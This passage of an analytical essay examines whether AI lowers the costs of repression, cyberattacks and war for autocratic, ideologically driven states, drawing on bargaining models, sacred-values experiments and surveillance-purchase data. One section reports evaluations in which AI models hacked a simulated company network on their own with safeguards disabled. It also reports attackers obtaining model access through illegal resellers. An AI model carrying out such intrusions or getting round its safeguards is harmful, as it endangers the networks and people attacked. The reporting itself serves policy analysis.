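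In war, AI would lower costs by sparing soldiers' lives. In the earlier example of Fearon's bargaining model, ruler A had a 60% chance of winning, war cost each side 10, and the bargaining range ran from 50 to 70. If autonomous weapons cut each side's cost to 2, A will accept no less than 58 and B will concede no more than 62. If A ignored the costs of war, the least A would accept is 60. That is only 2 more than if A counted them in full, whereas before the difference was 10. In this model, lowering the costs of war raises an ordinary ruler's minimum demand, just as ceasing to care about those costs would.

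Because the range is narrower, an A that counts costs now ends up at war if it overestimates its odds of winning by more than 4 percentage points, compared with more than 20 before. Lower war costs also give more influence to a doctrine that values fighting for its own sake. If A values the fighting at 5 and ignores losses, it demands 65. B would have accepted that before, but it now exceeds B's limit.

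These figures assume that soldiers' deaths make up most of a state's losses in war. That may be true of an expedition against a weak opponent. Between two well-armed states, ruined cities, lost trade and the risk of nuclear retaliation could far outweigh those deaths, and autonomous weapons do not remove them. If only A has the weapons, B still stands to lose 10 and will still concede up to 70, so the range is 12 wide and A simply gets better terms. Fewer casualties may affect elected leaders' decisions most, since voters punish them for deaths that an autocrat would ignore. The gap between democracies and ideological autocracies would then narrow because democracies had become more willing to fight.

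Attacks on computer networks are the clearest case of a falling price. The best current figures come from the UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), which describes a test of whether AI models can break into a simulated company network without human help. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. According to Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, with a median cost of $168 and a median time of 15.4 hours. The model it replaced, GPT-6 Astra, needed $429 and 42.6 hours. In April, the best model available had succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts on a much weaker network, which the AI Security Institute estimated would take a person 20 hours.

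The test conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a member of the public could do with them. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The $168 covers only the cost of running the model. A government without its own leading laboratory would first have to steal such a model, get round its safeguards or wait for an equivalent that anyone can download. The victim may also retaliate, whatever the attack costs to run.

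Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that officials at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre have seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap open models or with commercial models, buying access from illegal resellers. In one attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker gave the model only basic instructions, and it found and exploited a weakness within 90 minutes.

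The same officials say none of the attacks is novel and good security practice would prevent nearly all of them. Fast automated attacks are also noisy, which helps defenders notice them. So defenders can reduce what an attacker gains even when they can't make attacks more expensive. Most of these attackers are probably criminals rather than governments, but a poor government can download the same open models.

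The National Cyber Security Centre judges in *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change the goals of hostile actors, but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency. In the deployment rule, this lowers the cost without changing the ruler's aims or the weight the ruler gives to cost.

### Rulers who no longer need their people

Rulers have also had a practical reason to spare their subjects because they depend on them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that states serve human interests largely because they need citizens for labour, taxes and military service. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies built schools and extended political rights. Even a totalitarian state needs people to staff its security forces, and those people can refuse an order or stand aside while others overthrow the government.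 If machines do most of the work, their owners pay most of the taxes, and automated forces keep order, rulers lose much of this reason for restraint.

In the opening section's unrest example, a ruler with a cost weight of zero refrained because unrest would reduce the ruler's security by 8 units. Suppose AI helps the police predict and break up protests, so that the same economic loss reduces security by only 2 units. The security gain then falls only from 4 to 2, the total gain is 5, and this ruler deploys. A ruler with a cost weight of 1 compares 5 with 10 and still refrains.

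Here AI widens the gap between the two rulers. The indifferent ruler cares about economic loss only because he fears unrest, and automation weakens that fear. The ruler who minds the loss itself has a second reason to hold back, which automation doesn't affect. Automation has a similar effect on Wintrobe's totalitarian, who eases repression in a recession because poorer subjects are less loyal. If machines could do the work of loyal officials, such a ruler would have little reason to ease repression in hard times.

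How much governments depend on their citizens is harder to establish. Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and need little from taxpayers. These states tend to be less accountable to their citizens and can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. But oil states vary. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has spread the wealth widely, while most people in Equatorial Guinea remain poor. If AI income works like oil income, its effect will depend a good deal on the institutions a country already has.

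Oil states also still need human soldiers, so we can learn from them how rulers behave when they do not depend on taxpayers, but not how they behave when they do not depend on guards. Not needing guards may matter more for repression, because guards are a small group who can block it by refusing to act, and a ruler who can pay them may still doubt that they will shoot. Before AI, rulers had other ways to reduce this risk, such as using foreign fighters. A fully automated force would remove it more completely, provided the ruler could be sure who controlled it.

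Kulveit and colleagues say little about how doctrine complicates the argument. A ruler who wants to save souls or glorify a nation has a use for people who produce nothing. Such a ruler might keep feeding and schooling the faithful after their work had lost its value, when a purely self-interested ruler would stop. People outside the faith or the nation would not have this protection, and their economic usefulness may have been the main reason the state left them alone.

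### Governments that promise growth

By contrast, Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make autocracies less secure. Many governments without free elections justify their rule by economic growth. AI ties them more closely to the booms and busts of the world economy, and it raises output by reducing the need for human labour. If it succeeds, the government faces a growing number of redundant and disaffected citizens. Veitch adds that the usual tools of control fail on autonomous AI agents, because an autocrat cannot frighten them with prison or inspire them with loyalty to the party.

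An article in Lawfare describes a tacit bargain in China, in which citizens accept one-party rule in return for rising living standards. It argues that the government's commitment to stable employment is an underappreciated limit on how fast it can spread AI. The article also cites field experiments in which officials replied to 36% of local queries in China and 22% in the United States. This suggests Chinese officials worry about discontent, although answering a query costs far less than protecting a job.

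Concern about AI's effect on jobs has reached Chinese policy. Hunan Province's October 2025 plan for spreading AI emphasises assessing the risk to employment, according to Geopolitechs' *China will release policy document*. Beijing's labour arbitration authority has published cases establishing that replacing a role with AI does not count as a change of circumstances that would weaken a worker's contract rights. According to PBS's *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, unemployment among people aged 16 to 24, excluding students, is roughly three times the overall urban rate of about 5%. In the same report, the economist Eswar Prasad warns that AI could harm social stability by destroying jobs. Transformer's *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* identifies graduates as a particular concern, because the state's promise to them depends on exams and degrees leading to good work.

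The discussion so far covers only AI in offices and factories. A government that fears unrest among unemployed graduates has a reason to slow automation, but it also has a reason to buy more surveillance, because surveillance adds more to its security when unrest is likely. Exposure to economic trouble could therefore restrain the use of AI for automation while encouraging its use for surveillance.

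The need for growth may also be a weaker restraint on ideological autocracies, which this argument is meant to reassure us about, than on pragmatic ones. A government that has promised prosperity loses its main justification when growth stops, but one that claims to rule by divine command loses less, at least among believers, and can blame the hardship on its enemies.

Veitch and Kulveit et al. may both be right, but at different times. While machines can replace office workers but not police officers, automation angers people faster than it provides the means to control them. The danger to rulers would pass once the security forces were automated too. Nobody knows how long that will take, and a ruler who foresees the danger has reason to automate the police first.

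### The calibration dilemma

Surveillance will still make harmful mistakes however cheap it becomes. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* that the owner of any system for predicting who is dangerous faces a "calibration dilemma". The owner has to decide how suspicious a person must look before the system flags them. Lowering that threshold catches more real opponents but also more innocent people, and raising it does the opposite.

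The problem is worst when opponents are rare. In their example, a system that is 99% accurate screens a million people, of whom ten are real threats. If it is right 99% of the time about both groups, it flags 9.9 of the ten threats on average, and 1% of the other 999,990 people, or about 10,000. Only about one flagged person in a thousand is a threat, so the 1,000 officers in the labour example above would spend nearly all their time on people who had done nothing.

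A stricter threshold might cut the false alarms to 100 but find only five of the ten. The government would then have to decide whether catching the other five was worth 9,900 more false alarms. Anastasopoulos and Lian think governments tend to swing between the two errors, tightening control until there is a backlash and then abruptly loosening it, as they believe China did when it abandoned its zero-covid policy.

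A better AI system can reduce both false alarms and missed threats. Their claims that better AI cannot remove the trade-off, and that no amount of processing power can change the arithmetic of rare events, are therefore too strong as stated. The arithmetic depends on accuracy as well as on how rare threats are. At 99.9% accuracy there are about 1,000 false alarms, and at 99.99% about 100, with all ten threats almost certainly caught.

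Cheap AI also makes it affordable to run a second test on everyone the first one flags. If the second test is also 99% accurate and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first, about 100 innocent people remain flagged, along with an average of 9.8 of the ten threats. The second test helps much less if both make mistakes for the same reason. For example, both would probably flag a historian who reads a lot about revolutions.

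The data limit how well any program can predict who will rebel. Some innocent people behave exactly as a plotter would, some plotters behave like everyone else, and some people who will join a revolt next month have not yet thought of it. No program can separate people whose records are identical. Anastasopoulos and Lian argue that the records are also likely to be poor, because citizens learn what the system looks for and avoid it by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and because local officials hide or exaggerate trouble depending on what their superiors want to hear.

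These two reasons are stronger than the one based on rarity, because more computing power does not make officials honest. But people who evade detection by leaving their phones at home find it harder to organise a march, so the government benefits even when it catches nobody. On balance, better AI will probably weaken the trade-off without removing it, and we would need evidence, not just the argument from principle, to know by how much.

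The dilemma also applies mainly to finding unknown opponents. Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the state already has a suspect and wants to confirm that person's identity or location. Governments already know well many of the people they most want to silence, such as journalists and party rivals.

Religious rules are also easier to enforce because breaches are often common and visible. Suppose 100,000 people in a population of a million break a dress code. A system with 99% accuracy correctly flags 99,000 of them and wrongly flags 9,000 others, so 11 of every 12 flags are correct. Iran uses cameras to detect violations of its hijab rules, which are this kind of offence. A government enforcing a doctrine on everyone therefore has less trouble with false alarms than one hunting for ten conspirators, although it has far more offenders to punish.

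A ruler who does not mind punishing the innocent only partly escapes the dilemma. Such a ruler can choose a low threshold, arrest all 10,000 people, and ignore both the injustice and the lost work and taxes. But the arrests also affect the ruler's security. They remove about ten real threats, so if more than one in a thousand of the people wrongly arrested becomes an active opponent as a result, the ruler ends up with more enemies than before, regardless of how much weight the ruler gives to costs.

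False alarms also weaken deterrence because, as Anastasopoulos and Lian say, they teach citizens that compliance does not guarantee safety. The effect is limited in their example, where an innocent person has a 1% chance of being flagged and a real opponent a 99% chance, so obeying is still much safer. Obeying would lose that advantage only if the threshold were low enough to flag a large part of the population.

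A ruler who is indifferent to mistaken arrests could avoid their consequences more fully by also using automated security forces, so that the resulting resentment poses no threat. Doctrine can also help the ruler by changing what counts as a mistake. If it holds a whole minority guilty, the system only has to recognise members of that minority, and the ruler will consider hardly any of the arrests errors.

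### Chips, computing power and staff

Even a ruler who doesn't care about the expense or the injustice has to obtain the equipment. Anastasopoulos and Lian note that a few firms, above all NVIDIA, dominate the production of advanced chips. A few companies also control the leading models. This concentration tightens the budget constraint for a poor state under sanctions.

Cost limits some uses of AI more than others. Training a leading model takes enormous computing power, while running a downloaded one takes much less. A single attack on a network is cheap, but watching a population means running a model constantly for everybody. If it cost $20 a month to have a model read one person's communications, monitoring North Korea's roughly 26 million people would cost over $6 billion a year. That is most of the roughly $7.5 billion that Althaus and co-authors estimate for the country's whole military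 and nuclear programme. At $1 a month, it would cost about $310 million a year, or 4% of that estimate. Such a fall in price would expand surveillance there more than any change in the ruler's attitude to costs, provided that the state could obtain the chips and people had phones worth monitoring.

Skilled staff are scarce in such states too, because engineers can often earn more abroad and some will want to escape the doctrine. AI probably loosens this constraint faster than the one on chips. The attacker in Argentina needed little expertise to instruct the model. But Johnson also reports that models become a danger to national security when people combine them with well-built tools and human expertise, so a shortage of experts still matters for the most ambitious operations. An ally can fill some gaps by selling a finished system and sending people to install it.

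A shortage of chips may limit a regime's efforts to enforce its ideology more than its efforts to stay in power. If North Korea could get only a tenth of the computing power it needed to read everyone's messages, it could still monitor 2.6 million people, enough to cover the officers, officials and border traders who could most easily threaten the regime. That might satisfy a ruler who wants only to stay in power, but one who wants every citizen to think correctly would still lack the chips to monitor the other nine-tenths of the population.

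## Experiments on offering money for sacred values

AI lowers the cost of repression and war. Other governments can try to raise that cost with sanctions, or they can offer aid in return for restraint. Both approaches assume that people become more willing to give something up as the penalty or payment grows. Psychologists have tested this assumption by asking people living through a conflict to judge hypothetical deals, some of which include a payment or penalty.

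### Peace deals between Israelis and Palestinians

Ginges, Atran and colleagues (2007), in *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict*, surveyed 601 Jewish Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students. Half of the students identified with Hamas or Islamic Jihad. All the participants opposed the compromises they read about, such as giving up West Bank land or sovereignty over East Jerusalem. Some said they would reject such a compromise no matter how much it benefited their people. These participants, whom the researchers call moral absolutists, made up 46% of the settlers, 54% of the students and around 80% of the refugees.

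Each participant read one of three versions of a deal, chosen at random. In one experiment with settlers, the versions were:

- Plain deal: Israel gives up 99% of the West Bank and takes in no Palestinian refugees, and there are two states.

- Deal with money: the same, and the United States pays Israel $1 billion a year for 100 years.

- Deal with a symbolic concession: the same as the plain deal, and the Palestinians give up their claim to a right of return, which is sacred to them. Israel would take in no refugees under the plain deal either, so this concession had little practical value.

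The researchers then measured anger and disgust at the deal and support for violent opposition to it. Participants who were not absolutists objected less when the deal included money, as cost-benefit reasoning predicts. Absolutists were angrier about the deal with money than about the one without, and more supportive of violence against it. Researchers call this the backfire effect. It is statistically clear (p-values below 0.01, in tests that looked only for a difference in the predicted direction), but Ginges and colleagues give no effect sizes for it, so we can't tell how large it is.

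They do report effect sizes for the symbolic concessions, which had the opposite effect on absolutists. The odds of intense anger and disgust among students fell by about half, as did the odds that refugees would feel joy at news of a suicide attack. Among settlers, the odds of intense support for violence fell by three-quarters. If 20% of settlers had strongly supported violence under the plain deal, for example, that drop in the odds would reduce the share to about 6%. The concessions did not make people more confident that the deal would work, so greater confidence in the deal probably doesn't explain the change.

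A backfire effect goes further than indifference to cost, because threats make a ruler who reacts like the absolutists more determined. Suppose the ruler with a cost weight of 0.5 faces sanctions that would cost the country 4 if it deployed a surveillance system. The threat adds 2 to the weighted cost of deployment, but if defying it is worth 3 to the ruler, it makes deployment more likely. A threat of 10 adds 5, which would still discourage this ruler unless the value of defiance also grew.

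We know little about whether it grows, because none of these experiments compared small offers with large ones. The sums were also modest. Israel had about 7 million people at the time, so $1 billion a year came to roughly $140 per person. Absolutists who are insulted by $140 might still accept $100,000. But another deal offered settlers a life of peace and prosperity, free of war and terrorism, instead of money, and it also backfired.

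*Reframing Sacred Values* (Atran and Axelrod, 2008) reports some evidence on larger sums. In 2005, Atran and Axelrod's team asked families and supporters of Palestinian suicide bombers how much compensation society should pay a bomber's family. Respondents found 10,000 dinars more acceptable than 100,000, and a million much less acceptable than either. They were willing to replace a lost wage or a demolished house, but a large payment would have made the bomber seem to have acted for money. However, they were judging a reward for an act they admired, and nobody asked them to give anything up.

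### Iran's nuclear programme

The Israeli-Palestinian conflict is old and concerns holy places, so it may be an extreme case. In *Sacred values and conflict over Iran's nuclear program* (2010), Dehghani, Atran and colleagues looked for the same effect in a much newer dispute. They recruited 1,997 Iranians online and asked 1,418 about nuclear energy and 579 about nuclear weapons. The participants' average age was about 30, 83% were men, more than three-quarters had a degree, and over 40% lived abroad.

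The researchers counted a person as holding a sacred value if they said Iran should not stop the programme, however great the benefits. By this measure, 14% held nuclear energy sacred and 13% held nuclear weapons sacred. Participants then read about a proposed deal in which Iran and Israel would both give up their programmes and hand their facilities to the United Nations. One version added $40 billion for Iran, and another added further sanctions if Iran refused. Participants rated their approval, and how angry they expected Iranians to be, on 6-point scales.

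Money and sanctions had similar effects, so the researchers analyzed them together. Among the 193 people who held nuclear energy sacred, adding either one reduced approval and increased expected anger. Judging from the test statistics, approval fell by roughly 0.3 standard deviations and expected anger rose by roughly 0.4, both fairly small effects. The approval result is also fragile, because it is significant only in a one-sided test, which ignores changes in the unexpected direction (p = 0.04).

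Dehghani and colleagues found no significant backfire effect for nuclear weapons and concluded that the effect is specific to nuclear energy, but their data don't establish this. In a direct test, the difference between the two programmes was just short of significant for anger (p = 0.07) and far from significant for approval (p = 0.55). Only 75 people held the weapons sacred, so the experiment would probably have missed an effect as large as the one for energy. The conclusion is still plausible, because participants rated nuclear energy above nuclear weapons as a religious duty, a national value and a source of respect, and many Iranian religious leaders have declared nuclear weapons forbidden.

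Neither the offer of $40 billion (about $530 for each Iranian) nor the threat of sanctions changed the answers of the 86% who did not hold nuclear energy sacred. That result is also hard to explain if material pressure works. Sacred values can explain why economic offers made things worse with a minority in this experiment, but not why they failed with everyone else.

That minority may matter out of proportion to its size. People with sacred values were more religious and nationalistic, felt closer to the regime, and were more common inside Iran (15%) than among Iranians abroad (10%). The young, educated online sample probably underrepresents them, and they could be a much larger share of officials than of the public. But some of their defiance may come from misjudging costs. Those living in Iran believed that sanctions would hurt the countries imposing them more than they would hurt the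 Revolutionary Guard, the force that protects the regime.

An earlier pilot study, *Emerging sacred values* (Dehghani, Iliev and colleagues, 2009), had similar results, but it had only 72 participants, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Iranian Nukes* (2010), and did not separate nuclear energy from nuclear weapons. Atran, Ginges and the psychologist Douglas Medin worked on both Iranian studies and on the Israeli-Palestinian one. A replication by an independent team that fixed its analysis in advance would be stronger evidence than another study by the same group.

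### How absolute are sacred values?

*The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000) calls exchanging a sacred value for money a taboo trade-off. According to the theory, merely considering such an exchange is an offence, so someone who works out what price they would accept for betraying their country has already failed as a patriot, even if they turn the money down.

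Tetlock and colleagues had 228 people read about a hospital director who could spend $1 million either on a liver transplant for a five-year-old named Johnny or on other hospital needs. On a 7-point scale, outrage averaged 5.4 if the director chose the other needs and 2.5 if he saved Johnny. When he saved Johnny, outrage was about 3.4 if he thought for a long time first and 1.5 if he decided quickly. Other participants read about a director who had one liver for two dying boys, which the researchers call a tragic trade-off because both sides are sacred. These participants were less outraged when the director took a long time to decide (3.2) than when he decided quickly (4.4).

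A leader who admits to comparing holy land with a sum of money loses respect among believers, even after refusing the money. Leaders therefore have a reason to hide that they weigh costs, so their public vows never to bargain are weak evidence that they would refuse every offer.

Sacred values also depend on ideology, and people in democracies have them too. In another experiment, 127 American student activists were much more outraged by the buying and selling of things such as votes, organs and adoption rights than by ordinary purchases (4.5 against 2.7). Libertarians hardly minded such sales, while socialists objected even to some ordinary purchases.

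People sometimes give up values they have called absolute. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that they often accept a taboo trade-off once it is presented as routine or tragic. Iliev, Sachdeva and colleagues, in *Attending to Moral Values*, describe an example from Tetlock's research on people who firmly opposed a market in human organs. 40% changed their minds after the experimenter told them that sales would be allowed only to save lives that would otherwise be lost, and that the poor would get help to buy organs and protection from having to sell their own.

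Asking people to think harder has less effect. Baron and Leshner (2000), in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?*, asked 50 students about 13 actions, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes made by children. The students called more than half of these unacceptable whatever the benefits. They could often imagine benefits that might justify the actions when asked to, but they changed only 10% of those answers. In later experiments, people were less likely to rule out an action absolutely when the harm was small or improbable.

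Tetlock's organ-market subjects changed their minds when they learned that the sale would serve another value they cared about, even though the price had not increased. Much the same may have happened in *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), an experiment on using nuclear weapons, which many people regard as taboo. Nearly 3,000 participants chose between a ground war and a nuclear strike that would kill either 100,000 or 2 million people. Most of them read a forecast of American military losses in the ground war, which ranged from 100 to 40,000. They were weighing lives against lives, which is a tragic trade-off, and support for the nuclear strike rose steadily with the forecast losses.

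Israelis, too, have responded to the prospect of losing something they valued. *Current and Future Costs of Intractable Conflicts* found that information about what Israelis stood to lose from continued conflict influenced them more than information about what they could gain from peace. A concrete warning about the future of Israeli democracy could change the attitudes of non-religious participants. So a foreign government that wants to dissuade an ideologically driven state from a policy may do better to point out how the policy harms the ideology itself. For instance, it could argue that arresting women over their headscarves turns young people against religion.

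### Military AI and AI surveillance

Many people hold land and holy cities sacred in themselves, but a drone or a camera is usually a tool, which people may judge by what it does. In a poll that Gallup ran with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a non-profit, 48% of Americans opposed developing AI-enabled autonomous weapons and 39% supported it. Support rose to 53% if other countries developed them first, so for many Americans opposition depends on what rivals do. Axios' *Many oppose AI weapons — until China builds them* (2025) notes that this shift echoes how American defence officials frame the competition with China.

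An experiment by Ondřej Rosendorf and colleagues in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China provides better evidence from outside Western democracies. The Peace Research Center Prague's *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?* summarises it. The researchers varied the stated risk of hitting the wrong target and whether the enemy was a terrorist group or an aggressive state. People in all four countries responded to the risk in similar ways, and the type of enemy made no significant difference. Chinese respondents expressed more support for autonomous weapons overall, perhaps because they favour them more or because they are more careful about criticising the military in a survey.

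The similar response to risk counts against the idea that people under a one-party state ignore a weapon's drawbacks. It also fits *Algorithmic Aversion?*, a survey experiment in which Americans' attitudes to "killer robots" depended heavily on whether they thought the machines made more errors than human-controlled weapons.

However, people do not judge every weapon only by its results. David Allison, Stephen Herzog and Lauren Sukin asked Americans to compare military strikes that differed in civilian deaths, chance of success and type of weapon. According to the Peace Research Center Prague's *What makes a weapon too horrific to use?*, the type of weapon affected respondents' choices even when deaths and effectiveness were the same. Such a moral objection could restrain a government even when economic costs do not.

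These experiments varied errors, enemies and deaths, but not money, so they can't show whether an economic penalty would change anyone's mind about military AI. Polls on AI surveillance have the same limit. Rocco's *New Poll* describes one from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, in which 76% of Americans were concerned that AI could enable unprecedented government surveillance of citizens. But someone can be concerned about surveillance and still accept it in return for lower crime or lower taxes. The design that Ginges and colleagues used would suit this question well, since researchers could ask supporters of a religious dress code whether the state should remove the cameras that enforce it, with and without an offer of sanctions relief.

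The result would probably depend on what supporters thought they were giving up. If police officers could enforce the dress code instead, supporters might see the cameras as replaceable and accept the offer. But the offer could backfire if they saw it as a bribe to abandon the dress code.

A technology can also become sacred. Iran's nuclear programme had no ancient religious significance, but officials called it an inalienable right for years, and some Iranians came to treat it as one. A government could do the same with a national AI programme, particularly if foreign export controls made it a symbol of independence. Most people do not yet seem to have firm views that a government would need to overcome. *Cross-cultural narratives of weaponised artificial intelligence* (Bode et al., 2024) surveyed the public in France, India, Japan and the United States and found widespread uncertainty about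 regulating AI weapons.

### Interviews with leaders

All of these participants were answering hypothetical questions with nothing at stake for themselves, and very few of them will ever make such decisions. The closest evidence about people who might make them comes from interviews that Atran, Axelrod and a colleague held in February and March 2007 with leaders of Hamas, its rival Fateh and Israel. The leaders responded much as their publics had, except that they wanted something material in addition to the symbolic concession they required before serious negotiations could start.

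Musa Abu Marzouk, the deputy chairman of Hamas, rejected a peace deal without a right of return. When the interviewers added large-scale American aid to the offer, he answered, "No, we do not sell ourselves for any amount." He said an Israeli apology would be important, but only as a beginning, because Palestinians had lost houses and land. Binyamin Netanyahu, then Israel's opposition leader, answered "OK" when asked about a Palestinian state on the 1967 borders if Hamas and the other main factions recognised the Jewish people's right to a state. His conditions were that the Palestinians change their textbooks and that the border keep Ben Gurion Airport out of range of shoulder-fired missiles.

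These are only conversations, and the leaders had reasons to posture. Abu Marzouk would have lost standing in Hamas by naming a price to American academics, and Netanyahu risked little by agreeing to something Hamas was unlikely to do. Some leaders rejected any exchange. In a 2009 interview quoted in *What Sustains Wars*, Ramadan Shallah, the head of Islamic Jihad, told Atran and Axelrod, "I will never accept the existence of a state of Israel."

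Atran and Axelrod also give a historical example of this pattern in a government's actions. Israel was desperately short of money around 1950 and wanted compensation from West Germany, but it refused to discuss the matter until the Germans publicly expressed remorse for the murder of the Jews. Without that, the money would have looked like payment for forgiveness. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer expressed remorse in September 1951, in a speech that Atran and Axelrod call half-hearted. The speech was enough for talks to begin, and Germany later paid reparations.

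Followers' sacred values can constrain a ruler who holds none himself. Suppose a foreign government offers to pay a ruler to give up a surveillance system, and he values the payment 5 units more than the system. If accepting would anger his supporters and lose him security he values at 6 units, he will refuse, and he will look like a fanatic to outsiders. If a respectful public statement from the foreign government calmed his supporters enough to reduce that loss to 2 units, he would accept the same payment.

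## What cross-country and purchasing data show

Experiments record what people say about hypothetical deals, while records of what governments buy, sell and switch off let researchers compare how different kinds of state behave. A fair comparison has to account for wealth, because rich states can afford more cameras; for threats, because a state fighting an insurgency gains more from surveillance; and for regime type, because an autocrat with no doctrine may be as little constrained by courts and elections as a theocrat. If ideology matters in its own right, ideological states should still behave differently from other states with similar wealth, threats and regime types.

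Most researchers have measured regime type and not ideology, so their results bear on the claim only indirectly.

### Which governments use AI surveillance

The usual starting point is the political scientist Steven Feldstein's index in *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), which covers 176 countries and draws on news reports, company documents and other public sources. Feldstein found signs of AI surveillance in at least 75 of the countries, counting face recognition, software that guides police work, and "smart city" platforms that feed camera and sensor data into a command centre. Among advanced democracies, 51% had at least one of these, compared with 41% of weaker democracies, 41% of autocracies that hold elections and 37% of closed autocracies. Feldstein concluded that regime type is a poor predictor of adoption.

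Military spending was a better predictor of AI surveillance. Of the 50 countries with the largest military budgets, 40 had it (80%), compared with 35 of the other 126 (28%). Feldstein attributes this to big military spenders tending to have more money, better technology and more specific threats. He measures total spending rather than spending as a share of the economy, so the ranking partly reflects how large and rich countries are.

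Wealth could also hide a real difference between regimes. Suppose 60% of rich democracies and 80% of rich autocracies adopt the technology, along with 20% of poor democracies and 25% of poor autocracies. If three-quarters of democracies are rich but only a quarter of autocracies are, the overall rates are 50% for democracies and 39% for autocracies. These invented overall rates are close to the real ones, even though autocracies in the example adopt more at both levels of wealth. Feldstein found that less than a quarter of countries in sub-Saharan Africa had AI surveillance, and thought technological underdevelopment was the likely reason.

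A bigger weakness is that the index records only whether a country has the technology. Huawei, the Chinese equipment maker, gave the French town of Valenciennes a showcase system in 2017, and the index marks France "yes", just as it does China. In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, the surveillance-industry publication IPVM argued that the index misrepresents how much more China uses the technology than Western democracies do. Feldstein chose a yes-or-no measure because he thought there was too little information to score intensity of use without bias. He also says that autocratic governments are more prone to abuse these systems. So although the index is decent evidence that most kinds of government want AI surveillance, it shows very little about how far each will go in using it.

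Feldstein's *The Global Struggle over AI Surveillance* reports that the count had risen to 97 countries by 2022, 52 of them democracies. Some of the increase may come from a broader definition, since this version includes software that monitors social media. Feldstein also found the technology in 44 of 67 "swing states", which are weak democracies and regimes that mix democratic and autocratic features. As adoption spreads, a yes-or-no count becomes less useful for distinguishing between governments.

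Security threats again seem to drive many purchases. Feldstein mentions India, Pakistan, Iraq and Kenya, which variously face terrorism, insurgencies and large inflows of refugees, and Brookings' *Dealing with demand for China's global surveillance exports* notes that many leaders in adopting countries hope to reduce violent crime. Crime has not always fallen after these purchases. Lahore, Pakistan, installed 8,000 cameras in 2016, and total crime in the surrounding province rose or stayed flat over the next several years.

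Where governments do limit their use of AI, the reason is often law. The European Union's AI Act bans real-time face recognition in public places with narrow exceptions, while India has gone ahead with a national system under weak oversight, according to IDOS (2025), a German research institute. Cost probably doesn't explain the difference, because EU countries can afford the cameras at least as easily as India can. China strictly regulates private companies' use of face recognition but lets the state use it with minimal accountability.

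### Unrest and police purchases in China

To find out why a government buys surveillance, researchers need to know when and where it buys. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) matches security agencies' purchases in China with local unrest, by quarter and by prefecture, an administrative area smaller than a province. The unrest data cover 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020, collected from news reports. The purchase data come from almost 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, including 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from firms that make facial recognition.

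Security agencies bought more after unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (about 18 events in a quarter), purchases in the next quarter rose by 0.2 standard deviations, or roughly 0.7 contracts. That is a sizeable increase, since the average prefecture signed 1.7 such contracts a quarter. But the average amount of unrest was only 2.4 events a quarter, which at the same rate would add about 0.1 contracts.

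Something else, such as rapid economic change, might cause both unrest and purchases. To address this, Beraja and colleagues controlled for each prefecture's output, population and government revenue, and also used the weather. On a day when people are protesting somewhere in China, which prefectures get thunderstorms is largely chance, and the weather affects whether people there protest too. Unrest that the weather could explain also led to purchases, with an estimated effect of 0.35 to 0.38 standard deviations. But that estimate depends on how a computer randomly divides the data. The median over 100 divisions was 0.24, which is probably the safer figure.

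The same agencies bought more high-resolution cameras after unrest. A year after buying face recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits had desk jobs. One would expect this saving in labour if software replaces patrols.

Beraja and colleagues then tested whether the systems reduce unrest. Weather that favours protest led to less unrest in prefectures where security agencies had already bought more face recognition than in those where they had bought less. An increase of one standard deviation in the stock of face recognition cut the weather's effect by about a quarter, and a larger combined stock of face recognition and cameras cut it by more than half. AI bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies made no clear difference.

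This second result is less secure than the first. Although the weather is random, earlier purchases of face recognition were not, and places that bought a lot of it may also have had more informers or harsher courts. Controlling for police hiring barely changed the estimate, which is reassuring, but nobody can control for informers without data on them. The estimate is also close to the usual threshold for statistical significance, passing in some versions of the analysis and narrowly missing in others.

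We can't tell from this evidence whether ideology made China's government buy more, because the same party with the same doctrine governs every prefecture. The differences between prefectures fit the explanation that the government was trying to stay in power well, since officials bought surveillance where people were protesting and therefore where they expected it to be most useful. But a government committed to its ideology would presumably do the same, because it has to stay in power to carry out its doctrine.

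### When repression pays

China's suppliers gained economically from surveillance, whereas the forecasts that this claim criticises expect economic losses to restrain it. Beraja and colleagues followed firms that won their first security contract in a prefecture with above-median unrest. Over the next two years, these firms released about 10 more software products than they otherwise would have, an increase of 49%, and became three times as likely to start exporting. They released more products for both commercial customers and the government.

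Access to government data may explain much of this. One police contract in Heilongjiang province called for a face-recognition system covering at least 30 million people, and few companies could collect that many faces on their own. A firm can use what it learns from such data to build products for shops or banks.

In the deployment rule, a gain of this kind reduces the economic cost, and a large enough gain makes the cost negative. The ruler with a cost weight of 1 who expects a total gain of 7 refrains because the system costs 10. If the system also leads to new commercial software worth 4 to the country, the net cost is 6 and the ruler deploys it.

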